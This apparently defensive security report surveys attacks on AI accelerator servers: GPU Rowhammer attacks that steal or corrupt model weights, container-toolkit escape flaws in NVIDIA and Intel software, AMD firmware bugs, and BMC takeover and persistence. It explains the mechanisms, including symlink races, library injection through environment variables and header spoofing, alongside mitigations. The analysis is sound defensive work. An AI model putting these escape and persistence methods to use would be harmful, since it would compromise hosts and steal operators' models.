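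4. **Reaching the host.** A page-table entry can also point to host memory, so the attacker can use the GPU's direct memory access to attack the kernel.

The third stage already exposes the model weights. Lin and colleagues copied weights from a running language-model server. These are a fairly easy target because the server keeps them in the same memory for as long as it runs. They also stole private encryption keys that stayed on the card for less than a millisecond, succeeding in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

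In another test, they left the weights unchanged and altered a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Comparing the weights with a good copy would not have revealed the change.

The outcome of the fourth stage depends on the IOMMU. Two other teams published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in 2026. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that both gave attackers full control of the host, but only with the IOMMU disabled, as it is by default in the BIOS.

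*GPUBreach* worked even with the IOMMU on, because NVIDIA's driver used values from the memory it shares with the GPU without checking them. Normally only the GPU's firmware and hardware write there. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver did this. In one, it reserved space for 16 pieces of a message but accepted a larger count, so it overwrote the data that came next. This gave the attacker root on the host. The bug was present in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The team also tested the host stage on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but had to simulate the bit flips because neither card produced any.

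NVIDIA cannot repair the memory, but it can close this route to the host by having the driver check everything that comes from the GPU. The driver could also make the second stage much harder by keeping page tables away from users' data. The attack depends on unified virtual memory, which moves data automatically between host and GPU, and it fails if an administrator has turned that feature off. Lin and colleagues say it is unknown whether the attack works on a card divided by Multi-Instance GPU, NVIDIA's hardware partitioning, or with confidential computing switched on.

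### Error correction as a defence

NVIDIA's main advice after *GPUHammer* was to enable system-level error-correcting code (ECC), as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. On the A6000, ECC stores one byte of check code for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in a group flips, the hardware corrects it. If two flip, the hardware detects the error but cannot correct it, so the driver stops every program on the card. If three flip, the pattern can look the same as a single error in a fourth bit, in which case the hardware wrongly flips that bit too and continues running.

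ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows some programs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default on cards of this type. Enabling ECC was enough to stop all the attacks described so far, because they flipped so few bits that two or three flips almost never fell in the same 16 bytes.

*GPUThor* produced far more flips than earlier attacks. Those attacks activated the row next to the target no more than once or twice in each refresh interval, because a GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row. Lin and colleagues spread the requests so that the GPU did not merge them, and found that the memory's defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals. Using both findings, they could activate the neighbouring row 6.6 times as often as in *GPUHammer*.

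With ECC off, four NVIDIA workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) produced between about 73,000 and 378,000 bit flips per gigabyte. On the A6000, the time needed to find a usable bit and take over the host fell from almost 22 hours to about a minute.

The team could test ECC only on the A6000, because it rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes root access on four cards with ECC enabled, but the team demonstrated this only on the A6000.

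In four banks of that card, hammering caused 94 double-bit errors and one triple-bit error. Each double-bit error crashed every program on the GPU and forced a reset. An attacker could cause about one an hour, and since each takes 18 minutes to recover from, the server could be down almost a quarter of the time. The card also retires a damaged row after each such error and marks itself as defective after nine errors in one bank, a total the hammering reached in less than 18 hours.

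Double-bit errors can also give an attacker root. The driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs after an error, and in that time the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions. This route worked only with the IOMMU off, because with it on the attacker also has to exploit a bug in NVIDIA's driver, which takes longer than 10 milliseconds. The triple-bit error did not stop the attacker's program, which left enough time to exploit the bug, and Lin and colleagues obtained root with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Preparation took about four days, and gaining control of the GPU's memory then took less than two minutes.

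That last result rests on a single triple-bit error. But the team hammered only four of the card's roughly 384 banks, so a patient attacker could probably find more such errors. The experiment also assumed that no other tenant was using the GPU, which makes the driver's placement of page tables easier to predict.

| Attack | Flips per GB on the RTX A6000 | With ECC on | With the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|
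| *GPUHammer* | 16 | Stopped | No effect, because the attack stays on the card |
| GeForge | 18 | Stopped | Cannot take over the host |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 | Stopped | Still takes over the host |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Stopped | Cannot take over the host |
| *GPUThor* | 114,488 | Crashes the card and can take over the host | Still takes over the host, but with ECC also on it needs a triple-bit error |

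ECC and the IOMMU are still worth having, because together they turned an attack of about a minute into one that took days and caused errors an administrator can see.

### NVIDIA's response and what owners can monitor

The Toronto group reported *GPUBreach* to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. The group reported *GPUThor* on 29 April 2026. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August, and the researchers plan to release their exploit code on 15 November.

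OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among American research institutions, passed the notice on to its members. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU and no longer presents ECC as sufficient by itself. It also advises customers to review how they share GPUs and to use its data-centre products where security matters most. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host, but the triple-bit result supports only the claim that it limits the route.

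The attack has no CVE identifier, so CVE scanners will miss it, and administrators have to keep their own list of cards and what memory each one uses. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

NVIDIA also recommends monitoring corrected and uncorrected memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and retired rows. A sudden rise in corrected errors is probably the most useful sign, because hammering causes many single-bit flips for each double-bit or triple-bit one. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops counting, so an alert should respond to the first jump rather than wait for a high total. The list of retired rows does not help against triple-bit errors, because the card wrongly treats them as corrected.

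### Other memory and other vendors

*GPUThor* caused no flips in tests on cards with HBM, the stacked memory used in most large data-centre accelerators, including AMD's Instinct series. It also failed on cards with GDDR6X and on newer cards with GDDR6. This does not prove that such hardware is safe, because the attack exploits details of one generation's memory defences, and attackers may find patterns that work on others. Researchers published an experimental analysis of Rowhammer in HBM2 chips in 2023.

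Newer memory also has error correction inside the memory chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that this is always on in the Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it. It should correct isolated bit flips, but it also hides some of the errors that would warn an administrator, and researchers have already defeated it on ordinary processors. Not all data-centre cards use HBM. OSG points out that NVIDIA's A10 uses GDDR6, although NVIDIA has not confirmed that the card is vulnerable.

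All five GPU attacks were on NVIDIA cards, so their results do not measure the risk on Instinct, Gaudi, Ascend, Tenstorrent or Qualcomm hardware. Memory type is only a rough guide to that risk. Tenstorrent's cards use GDDR6, like the A6000, but memory from another manufacturer or a later year may behave quite differently. An attacker would also have to work out where each vendor's driver places its page tables and whether the driver accepts messages from the chip without checking them.

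Before signing a contract, buyers can ask the vendor who made the memory, whether ECC is on by default, whether the host can read the error counts, and whether the driver checks what the chip sends it. If the vendor can't answer, it is safer not to let tenants who distrust each other share a card.

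## Container toolkits and device plugins: the escapes of 2024 to 2026

A flaw in the software that connects accelerators to containers can give an attacker control of the host as soon as someone starts a malicious container image. This is easier than taking over a host through a GPU's memory, which requires careful preparation and works only on certain cards. Researchers found three such flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit in 2024 and 2025. In August 2026, Intel disclosed a flaw in the equivalent software for Gaudi.

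A container normally can't access the host's devices. To use an accelerator, it needs the device files that programs use to send ioctls to the driver and, for some chips, libraries that match the driver's version. The programs that add these to the container run as root on the host, but some of the files they handle come from whoever built the image.

### From a request to a running container

Kubernetes groups containers into pods, which an agent called the kubelet starts on each server. Device plugins let a vendor add support for its hardware without changing Kubernetes itself. They entered Kubernetes in version 1.8 and became stable in version 1.26, according to Kubernetes (2022). A plugin and the kubelet exchange messages through Unix sockets, which look like files and connect programs on the same machine.

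Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* describes the first half of the process. The second half depends on the vendor, and Wiz, a cloud security company that found two of the three NVIDIA flaws, describes how that half works with NVIDIA's toolkit.

1. **Registration.** The plugin opens a socket in a directory that belongs to the kubelet, then registers through the kubelet's own socket. It sends the name of its socket, the protocol version and the name of the resource it offers, such as `nvidia.com/gpu`. After that it sends a list of its devices. No data from any container is involved.
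2. **Request.** A user submits a pod that asks for, say, two devices. Kubernetes accepts only a whole number here. But the user also chooses the image, the environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts) and the volumes, which are directories that several containers can share.
3. **Allocation.** The kubelet picks two free devices and sends the plugin an allocation request. The plugin may clean or prepare the chips. Its reply lists the changes that the container needs: device files, mounts (host files or directories that will appear inside the container), environment variables, annotations, or the names of devices described elsewhere. An attacker controls little here except the number of devices.
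4. **Definition.** The kubelet passes the reply to the container runtime, which combines it with the image's own settings. The image's environment variables enter at this point. On an NVIDIA server, NVIDIA's runtime then adds a hook, an instruction to run one of NVIDIA's programs during set-up.
5. **Preparation.** A program called runc creates the container's separate view of the system and runs the hook as root on the host. The hook mounts device files, libraries and tools into the container. It works among files that the attacker may have written, and some types of hook also receive the image's environment variables.
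6. **Start.** runc applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the program in the image.

In its older mode, NVIDIA's hook also reads an environment variable for the list of GPUs to attach. Unless an administrator restricts this, an image can set the variable to include GPUs that Kubernetes never allocated to the container.

All three NVIDIA escapes happened in step 5. The hook runs before the container's restrictions are fully in force, so an administrator cannot contain a flaw in the hook by tightening those restrictions.

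The protocol also has a call that lets the plugin reset the device just before a container starts. This reset might clear what the previous tenant left in the chip's memory. The call is optional, so operators may want to ask whether their vendor's plugin implements it.

### The first flaw and its incomplete fix

Wiz came across the toolkit by accident while investigating whether customers who share a GPU could access each other's models and prompts. The investigation started with NVIDIA's kernel modules and libraries, but Wiz set it aside because the toolkit had so many possible ways to escape a container.

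The flaw it reported, CVE-2024-0132, is a check-then-use race like those in kernel drivers, except that the attacker changes a file path instead of a length. An image may contain newer CUDA libraries than the host's driver was built for, so NVIDIA's toolkit has a compatibility feature that mounts these libraries from one directory of the container into another. The toolkit looked up the paths once, then mounted the files one by one. Between the lookup and the mount, a crafted image could redirect one of those paths with a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). Because the toolkit was working from the host, it followed the link out of the container and mounted the host's whole file system inside the container.

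The attacker could then read every file on the host, including any weights stored there. The mount was read-only, but Linux lets a program send commands to a socket on a read-only mount. Wiz used the socket of Docker, which managed the containers, to start a container with full privileges and take over the host. The same method works wherever a monitoring agent or plugin has a read-only mount of a host directory that contains such a socket.

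Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit and version 24.6.2 of the GPU Operator, a package that installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. According to Wiz (2024), Amazon's Kubernetes customers had access to patched images by 2 October, but an organisation with its own servers has to rebuild its images itself.

Wiz, which sells cloud security software, estimated that the flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments but gave no method. The figure probably counts environments that had the toolkit, not all of which were necessarily in danger, since an attacker also had to get a malicious image onto the server. Wiz's tests on real services are better evidence. It found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, and that in some cases an attacker could have compromised a whole Kubernetes cluster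 shared by several customers.

The fix was incomplete. It blocked some cases in which the source of a mount was a symbolic link, but an attacker could bypass it with shared volumes and another race. Yupeng (2025) explained this in *CVE-2025-23359*, posted to a public security mailing list, and credited Lei Wang, a colleague at Huawei, with the discovery. Others noticed the problem too. Wiz says NVIDIA's own security team identified it, and Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* says its researchers found it while reviewing the patch.

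NVIDIA gave the bypass its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359, and fixed it in February 2025. The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (2025) lists toolkit 1.17.4 and GPU Operator 24.9.2 as the fixed versions. A site that had installed the first fix on release day remained vulnerable for more than four months, while its scanner probably showed CVE-2024-0132 as closed.

Version 1.17.4 is safe by default, but an optional setting lets the toolkit use compatibility libraries from the container again, which according to Trend Micro brings the flaw back. As with AMD's fix for leftover data, a check has to cover the setting as well as the version. The press covered Trend Micro's findings only in April 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), two months after the second fix. A reader who saw only the headline about an incomplete patch could easily have concluded that no fix existed.

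Trend Micro also describes a related problem in Docker on Linux. When containers start with several shared mounts, the host can keep entries in its mount table after the containers stop. If the table grows large enough, Docker can't create new containers and administrators can't log in over the network. Rapid growth of the mount table is therefore a useful sign of both this problem and escape attempts.

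### An environment variable from the image

The third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, did not require a race condition. NVIDIA had added another hook for the same compatibility feature, and hooks of this type inherit the image's environment variables unless their developers prevent this. Some standard Linux variables make a program load extra libraries when it starts, so an image could use them to load its own code into the hook, which runs as root on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that three lines in the image's definition file were enough.

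Wiz entered the flaw in the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published the details two days later, so administrators had very little time to patch before attackers could read how the escape worked. The first fixed version of the toolkit is 1.17.8. Wiz lists GPU Operator releases up to and including 25.3.1 as vulnerable, but the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), stops at 25.3.0. It is safer to check the toolkit's version on each server, because the faulty code runs in the toolkit.

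According to the MITRE record, versions before 1.17.5 had the flaw only in the toolkit's newer mode, which is based on the Container Device Interface (CDI). Versions 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 had it in the older mode too. A site that used the older mode and had installed 1.17.4 to fix the second flaw therefore became vulnerable to the third when it installed the next update.

NVIDIA also published a workaround for servers that cannot be upgraded immediately, which is to disable the compatibility hook in the settings. All three flaws came from the hook, which many sites don't need. An organisation can leave it off permanently if it keeps its host drivers as new as the CUDA libraries in its images.

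NVIDIA scored the flaw 9.0. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, but its assessment dates from 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published the details, so it is little evidence of what attackers did later. Wiz points out that internet exposure is a poor guide to urgency here, because the attack arrives inside a container image. Servers that run images from outside the organisation should take priority, even if nobody can reach them from the network.

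Other companies also had to ship the fix in their own packages. In its security notice on the flaw (2025), Huawei Cloud tells customers to upgrade the gpu-device-plugin add-on to version 2.8.4. A team that tracked only NVIDIA's version numbers would not have recognised 2.8.4 as the fix. Huawei Cloud last updated the notice on 20 August, 36 days after NVIDIA's bulletin, though it may have released that version of the add-on earlier. Until then, it advised customers not to run untrusted images.

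### A flaw in Gaudi's container runtime

Intel's gaudi-container-runtime does for Gaudi chips what NVIDIA's toolkit does for GPUs. On 11 August 2026 Intel disclosed CVE-2026-32677, a path traversal in versions before 1.24.0. In a path traversal, an attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the directory a program is supposed to stay in. The general weakness is the same as in NVIDIA's first two flaws, where privileged code used a path that someone else could influence.

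Intel has published much less about this flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-32677* (2026), which copies the official record, says that an ordinary user with local access may be able to gain higher privileges if certain conditions hold and another user does something passively. Starting a crafted image would fit that last condition, but Intel does not say whether the path comes from an image or whether an attacker can get from a container to the host. Administrators should treat the flaw as a possible container escape until Intel rules that out.

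The record also places the flaw in "Ring 3: User Applications". This label doesn't mean the flaw is harmless, because ring 3 is the processor mode for everything outside the kernel, including programs running as root. NVIDIA's hook also runs in ring 3.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-32677* (2026) adds an AI-generated analysis, according to which an attacker can read or write arbitrary files on the host. Intel's description doesn't go that far. Automated text like this isn't evidence, though it may be the most detailed account an administrator can find when a vendor publishes only a short description.

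| Flaw | Software | Error | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Check-then-use race | 9.0 or 8.3 | – | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Bypass of the first fix | 8.3 | – | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Hook accepts the image's environment variables | 9.0 | – | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-32677 | Intel gaudi-container-runtime | Path traversal | 7.3 | 5.4 | 1.24.0 |
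| CVE-2025-24313 | Intel Device Plugins for Kubernetes | Improper access control | 4.4 | 6.7 | 0.32.0 |

Most reports give the first flaw a CVSS score of 9.0, but OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) lists 8.3, with the same vector as the bypass.

Intel scored the Gaudi flaw 5.4 under CVSS 4.0. A CVSS 3.1 score of 7.3 appeared later and allows a fairer comparison with NVIDIA's 9.0. Part of the remaining gap comes from scope, which is changed (S:C) for NVIDIA's flaw and unchanged (S:U) for Gaudi's. With changed scope, the Gaudi flaw would score 8.2. The correct scope depends on whether an attacker can cross from a container to the host, which Intel has left unclear.

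The other Intel flaw in the table, CVE-2025-24313, lets someone who already has high privileges disrupt a service. Arawa's *CVE-2025-24313* (2025) lists its score as 4.4 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.7 under CVSS 4.0. The Gaudi flaw scores clearly higher under 3.1 but lower under 4.0, so a team that sorts by the newer score would fix CVE-2025-24313 first, even though the Gaudi flaw could allow a takeover.

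### How much attention each flaw received

Wiz named its 2025 discovery and published detailed accounts of both flaws it found, and cloud providers issued their own notices. The Gaudi flaw became public on a day when Intel released 42 advisories covering 72 flaws. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* only names it in a long list of medium-severity problems, next to a vLLM plugin for Gaudi. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32677* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats Intel's description without adding analysis.

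OpenCVE puts the likelihood that attackers will exploit the Gaudi flaw below 1%, and CISA's list of exploited flaws does not include it. Both are reasonable grounds for fixing something else first in an ordinary office, but weaker grounds on a server full of Gaudi chips. Few organisations own such servers, so attacks on them would be rare and hard to notice, even if a capable attacker were interested in one particular owner.

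NVIDIA's first fix failed, and researchers at other companies noticed because they were reading its patches closely. If Intel's fix had a similar gap, far fewer people would be looking for it. An organisation that depends on Gaudi could pay for a few days of review to check whether the new code also handles symbolic links and shared volumes. The reviewers would compare version 1.24 with 1.23, or with whichever release the organisation ran before the fix.

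Some scanners will not report flaws in these components. Debian's *CVE-2025-24313*, which covers the flaw in Intel's Kubernetes plugins, has only the note "NOT-FOR-US: Intel", meaning that Debian does not package the software. A scanner that relies on Debian's data would miss the flaw, even on a Debian server where someone had installed the plugin from Intel's own image. Intel lists its advisories by product, but under several names. It published advisories for "Gaudi Software Installer" in May 2025, "Device Plugins for Kubernetes" that August and "Gaudi Software" in November. A search for the exact name of one component would miss the others.

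### What a device plugin needs

None of the three NVIDIA escapes came from a flaw in a device plugin, but plugins often run with far more privilege than they need. Kubernetes' documentation says that a plugin "must run in a privileged security context" because only privileged programs can access the directory that holds the kubelet's socket. The easiest way to meet this requirement is to run the plugin's container with the `privileged` setting, which also avoids trouble on hosts that restrict which files a container may open.

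To write to a root-owned directory, though, a plugin usually only needs to run as root inside its container with that directory mounted. The table compares permissions that may appear in a plugin's manifest, the file that specifies how Kubernetes runs it.

| Permission | Does the protocol need it? | What it gives an attacker who controls the plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to the kubelet's plugin directory | Yes | Can register devices and answer allocation requests |
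| The chip's device files and status files | Usually, to count chips and check their health | Can call the driver |
| Write access to the directory of CDI descriptions | Only if the plugin writes them | Can have root run a program when a container next starts |
| The kubelet's pod-resources socket | No, monitoring agents use it | Can see which pod has which chip |
| The host's network | No, because the messages use local sockets | Can reach services that listen only on the host |
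| The `privileged` setting | No, though a plugin that resets or divides chips may need some of its powers | Has the host immediately |

AMD, Intel and Huawei plugins do different amounts of work beyond the protocol, so they need different permissions. A plugin that only counts and assigns whole chips should need only the permissions in the table's first two rows. One that divides a chip among several containers may also need to change the driver's settings. If a vendor's manifest includes more permissions than the table suggests, the administrator can remove them one at a time on a test server and see what stops working. Any release may add a mount or a setting, so someone should compare the new manifest with the old one at each upgrade.

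Removing the `privileged` setting from a device plugin only partly reduces the risk. The plugin's reply to an allocation request can include mounts, and the protocol does not restrict which host directories they come from. An attacker who controls the plugin could therefore mount the host's entire file system, with write access, into the next container that is allocated an accelerator. They would need to create a pod that requests an accelerator or wait for someone else to create one. Removing the setting still helps against flaws that let an attacker read files or crash the plugin without controlling its replies.

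A plugin's image therefore deserves the same care as a kernel driver. Clusters normally run plugins as a DaemonSet, which places a copy on every suitable server. SentinelOne's *GPU Device Plugins* points out that this spreads any weakness to all of them. An administrator can keep a copy of the image in the organisation's own registry and refer to it by its cryptographic hash, so that nobody can replace it by publishing another image under the same version number. The packages that install plugins often install a metrics exporter too. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports a flaw in NVIDIA's exporter.

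### Device descriptions in place of vendor code

NVIDIA's first two flaws arose because code running as root searched the image to decide what to mount. CDI avoids this by making most of those decisions in advance. A vendor's tool writes a description file on the host that lists the device files, mounts, environment variables and hooks for each device. When a container requests a device by name, such as `vendor.com/gpu=gpudevice1`, the container runtime looks up the entry and makes the listed changes. Device plugins can answer allocation requests with CDI names, a feature that has been stable since Kubernetes 1.31.

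Sites that used CDI were not vulnerable to CVE-2024-0132, and Yupeng recommended CDI as a workaround for the bypass. But a CDI description can still contain hooks, and CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in one of them. Version 1.17.3 of NVIDIA's toolkit was vulnerable in both modes, to the bypass in the older mode and to CVE-2025-23266 in CDI mode.

CDI's main advantage for a defender may be that an administrator can read the description file and see which programs will run as root when a container starts. If the file lists no hooks, no vendor code runs among the image's files. AMD's chips are well suited to running without hooks, because a ROCm image normally carries its own libraries and the container needs little more than the device files. However, the administrator has to protect the directory that holds the descriptions and create new ones after driver updates that move or rename the libraries.

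Even without vendor hooks, runc still has to mount things into a container that it has not finished restricting. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three flaws in runc itself, two of which let an attacker redirect a mount with a symbolic link. Far more people have examined runc than any accelerator vendor's hook, and it still had these flaws, so such mistakes are hard to avoid. A server with no NVIDIA software therefore still needs prompt updates to runc. Wiz concludes from both of its discoveries that tenants who distrust each other need a stronger barrier than a container, such as a virtual machine.

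Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) is a newer way for a pod to request hardware. A device plugin lets the pod request only a whole number of devices, while DRA lets it refer to a claim that can specify properties, such as a minimum amount of memory. The kubelet's record of each claim contains CDI device names, so the container still receives its accelerator through a CDI description, including any hooks in it.

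DRA gives administrators finer control over who may use which hardware, but it does not remove the vendor's privileged program from the server. The DRA driver that replaces the plugin also publishes details of its devices to the cluster, which requires credentials that an ordinary plugin doesn't need. A claim can contain settings in the vendor's own format, which the driver has to interpret, so a user who could previously send little more than a number to the vendor's code can now send it a block of structured data. Parsing such data is a common source of mistakes, and the drivers for less common chips will probably get the least testing. A site that assigns whole chips to its containers gains little from DRA, and a device plugin that uses CDI without hooks would expose less code to attack.

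## Firmware and board management controllers

An attacker who escapes from a container and becomes root on the host can lose that access when the owner erases the disk and reinstalls Linux. To keep access, the attacker can try to run code on one of the small processors below the operating system. An accelerator has several of these processors, and the server board has another, called the baseboard management controller (BMC).

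### What survives a reinstallation

Some firmware is stored in flash memory on the card or the board, where it survives reinstalling the operating system. Other firmware is an ordinary file on the host that the driver loads onto the chip at each start. Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 loads even its early boot code this way. According to the Linux kernel documentation, its boot ROM fetches the next stage from the host and validates it before running it.

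AMD distributes its firmware fixes in more than one package, so the ROCm version alone doesn't show whether all the firmware is up to date. AMD's recent fixes for video firmware came with ROCm, but it fixed a flaw in the MI300X's power management firmware with a separate package, BKC 24.13 (AMD, 2025). To fix another flaw, CVE-2021-46745, owners of the MI210 and MI250 need both ROCm 6.4 and a package called MU4.

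| Processor | Who signs its code | Who can send it commands | Does reinstalling the operating system remove an intruder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's security processor | AMD | The driver, sometimes on behalf of ordinary programs | Not from flash |
| AMD's power controller | AMD | The driver, including a guest's driver in a virtual machine | Not from flash |
| AMD's video engine | AMD | Programs with access to the accelerator, through the driver | Usually, if the owner also cuts the power |
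| Management controller on NVIDIA's HGX boards | NVIDIA | An administrator of the BMC | No |
| BMC | Usually the server's manufacturer | Anyone on its network, and root on the host | No |

Cutting the power matters because an accelerator may stay powered, and keep running its old firmware, while the server restarts.

AMD also puts a security processor in its CPUs. The *AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) Firmware Integration Guide*, from the open-source boot firmware project coreboot, lists the files for this processor, including power management firmware and a key for verifying debug-unlock messages from AMD's server. If AMD's accelerators work the same way, someone who stole AMD's private keys could sign firmware and unlock the chip for debugging.

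### Five flaws in AMD's firmware

AMD disclosed five firmware flaws in its Instinct accelerators in the 10 February 2026 bulletin that also covers the driver flaws described earlier.

| Flaw | Processor | Error | CVSS 3.1 | Instinct models | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-36319 | Video engine | Debug code left active | 8.8 | MI300A, MI300X, MI308X, MI325X | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| CVE-2023-31323 | Security processor, link code | Type confusion | 7.9 | MI210, MI250, MI300A, MI300X | ROCm 6.2 |
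| CVE-2023-31313 | Power controller | Passes on malformed messages | 7.2 | MI210, MI250 | ROCm 6.4.2 |
| CVE-2023-31324 | Security processor, link code | Check-then-use race | 7.0 | MI210, MI250, MI300A, MI300X | ROCm 6.4 |
| CVE-2023-20548 | Security processor | Check-then-use race | 7.0 | MI210, MI250, MI300A, MI300X | ROCm 6.2 |

AMD had released all five fixes by July 2025, well before it disclosed the flaws.

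The first flaw comes from test code that lets developers read and write hardware registers, the small storage cells that control how each part of a chip behaves. AMD left this code in the released video firmware, so an attacker with an ordinary account could send a crafted command that makes the video engine access registers for them. The flaw's severity score drops from 8.8 to 6.3 under CVSS 4.0, which rates damage to the faulty component separately from damage to other systems. AMD rates the damage to the component as low and the damage to other systems as high, and the rating for other systems matters more on a shared server.

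An AI server has a video engine because some models work with images and video. When the accelerator decodes compressed frames, the host doesn't have to decode them or send the much larger uncompressed frames to the accelerator. AMD's graphics cards share the engine's design, and the bulletin lists the same flaw for the Radeon RX 7000 gaming series. A server that runs only a text model may never decode a frame, but the firmware is still there for an attacker to use. Its owner can ask AMD whether the engine can be safely switched off.

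AMD has disclosed two related flaws in the JPEG decoding hardware, and ROCm 6.3 fixes both. CVE-2024-36312, disclosed in August 2025, let a malicious virtual machine on an MI300A or MI300X read and write the physical memory of the host and of other virtual machines. This would defeat the virtual machine isolation that Wiz recommends for tenants who distrust each other. CVE-2024-36323, which AMD (2026) disclosed in May, let a process or virtual machine reach JPEG cores that belonged to another.

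Three of the February flaws are in the security processor, two of them in code for the links between accelerators. Chips that share a large model exchange data over these links, and a program on the security processor handles some of the link commands. A malformed argument could cause a type confusion in this code, making it treat one kind of data as another, such as a plain number as a memory address. The code also had a race, similar to those in kernel drivers, in which an attacker could change a command while it was being processed. For all three flaws, AMD rates the possible loss of integrity as high and the loss of confidentiality as low, so it seems to expect tampering more than data theft.

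Exploiting the power controller flaw requires high privileges. An attacker with root can already read weights in host memory, so the main gain would be running code where it is hidden from Linux.

ROCm 6.4.2 contains all five fixes but not the later fix for CVE-2023-31317. This vulnerability could let an attacker with low privileges read or write protected memory through the security processor, and possibly run code there. AMD fixed it for the MI210 and MI250 in ROCm 7.0 in September 2025 and disclosed the vulnerability in May 2026.

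AMD's staff found all five February flaws and 16 of the 21 in the May bulletin. Outsiders reported the other five, only one of which was in the chip's firmware. Outsiders usually need a card and knowledge of undocumented commands to test firmware, so a low number of published flaws is even weaker evidence of safety for firmware than for drivers.

Some firmware cannot be patched after it leaves the factory. AMD does not plan to fix CVE-2024-21950 on four MI300-series models because the faulty code is in a boot stage that it locks at the factory. The flaw has a severity score of only 1.8, and AMD says the affected firmware holds no GPU data that could leak. If a serious flaw were found in the same boot stage, owners would have to isolate the card or replace it.

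### What an intruder in the BMC can do

A BMC has its own processor and network address, and it keeps running when the server is off. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) lists what a single login provides: the server's keyboard and screen, power switch, serial console, firmware updates, and the ability to start it from a virtual USB disk. An intruder with that login can start the server from their own disk image and copy the model files from any unencrypted disk.

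*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how an NVIDIA security team tested a similar route on a widely used BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI). The team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. After taking over the BMC, it used the remote screen to change the server's boot settings and got a command line on the host without a password. The disk was unencrypted, and Secure Boot, which should stop a server from starting unsigned boot software, was off. The team confirmed that the BMC could also disable Secure Boot by writing to the flash chip that holds the server's boot settings.

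NVIDIA's HGX boards, which carry several GPUs, have their own management controller. The UAE Cyber Security Council describes a flaw on Hopper boards, CVE-2024-0114, that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to this controller too. Its severity score is 8.1, and firmware 1.6.0 fixes it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the same kind of flaw on the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. An intruder in the BMC may therefore be able to move on to the GPU board.

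Attackers can also go from the host to the BMC. Many servers have a local channel called KCS through which root can send commands to the BMC without a separate password. An attacker who has escaped from a container could use it to create a BMC account, then return through the BMC after the owner reinstalls the host.

Removing such an intruder is difficult because the firmware already running on the BMC normally installs updates, and a compromised BMC could report success without changing anything. Rewriting the flash chip with an external programmer or replacing the board is safer. Buyers of second-hand accelerator servers have the same problem. *A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes the company's 2019 demonstration that malicious BMC firmware could stay on a rented server from one customer to the next.

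### The MegaRAC authentication bypass

Many manufacturers build their BMCs on AMI's MegaRAC software. SecurityWeek lists NVIDIA, Huawei and Qualcomm among them, so the same code can run beneath very different accelerator stacks. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker take full control of the BMC without a password.

The flaw is in Redfish, the web interface administrators use to manage a server. MegaRAC can let the server's own operating system use Redfish over an internal link without logging in. It identified requests from that link by an address in the request's header, which the sender can set. An attacker could therefore pose as the server's operating system and create an administrator account.

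Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* gives an AMI flaw a CVSS score of 10.0 when the BMC is on the internet, and 9.6 under version 3 when an attacker can reach the BMC only from an adjacent network. A search found roughly 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers on the internet. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in firmware for an Asus server and for the HPE Cray XD670, which Network World says customers use for AI and high-performance computing.

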